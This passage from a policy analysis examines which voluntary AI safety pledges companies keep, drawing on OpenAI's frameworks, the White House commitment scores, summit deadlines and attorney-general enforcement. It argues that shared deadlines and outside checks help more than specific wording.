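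OpenAI hasn't fully kept to the first framework either. It wrote that it would review the text at least once a year. By September 2026 the framework was 17 months old and didn't mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation. OpenAI may have reviewed it without changing anything, but a careful reviewer would have noticed the omission. On 18 August OpenAI said it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later, and the update hadn't appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September.

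### Which pledges do companies keep?

The White House scores give only limited support to the idea that companies keep specific pledges more often than vague ones. Few companies got credit for "empowering" their safety teams, which is vague, and none for helping citizens understand AI. But only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats, which is a specific pledge. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Cost and commercial advantage explain these results better than the wording of the pledges does.

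Specific wording is still valuable because it lets other people notice when a company breaks a promise. Journalists could not have reported OpenAI's missing 20% if the company had promised only to take alignment seriously. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. OpenAI's computing pledge stated a goal but did not specify that evidence.

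Deadlines seem to help more. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their safety frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, just before the summit in France that the Seoul signatories had agreed on as their deadline. Companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to have finished in the same week. xAI also published a draft that week and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. A self-imposed deadline is probably easier to miss than one a company shares with its rivals and a dozen governments.

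The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two commitments OpenAI made to the same official in its 2025 agreement with California. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second nonprofit-only director and did so on time. It also agreed to publish an annual report, with no fixed date, and isn't known to have done so. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because an appointment is easier than a candid report and brings better publicity.

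Outside enforcement has a mixed record. Rajgopal, in a Columbia Business School article, asks why anyone should bother with commitments if nobody can hold companies to them. He suggests that customers can help to do so, as they did by boycotting Nike over child labour. But companies also respond to enforcement by promising less, as OpenAI apparently did in its second framework, or by leaving the arrangement, as xAI did in Nevada. Enforcement works better when the company can't rewrite the pledge on its own. The attorneys general obtained such terms from OpenAI because it needed their agreement to restructure.

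It is hard to tell from pledges that companies write for themselves whether dates and penalties make a pledge more likely to be kept, because a lab will tend to attach them to things it already expects to do. In a fairer test, a regulator would choose which commitments get a deadline and an outside check, then see whether the labs keep those more often than the rest.
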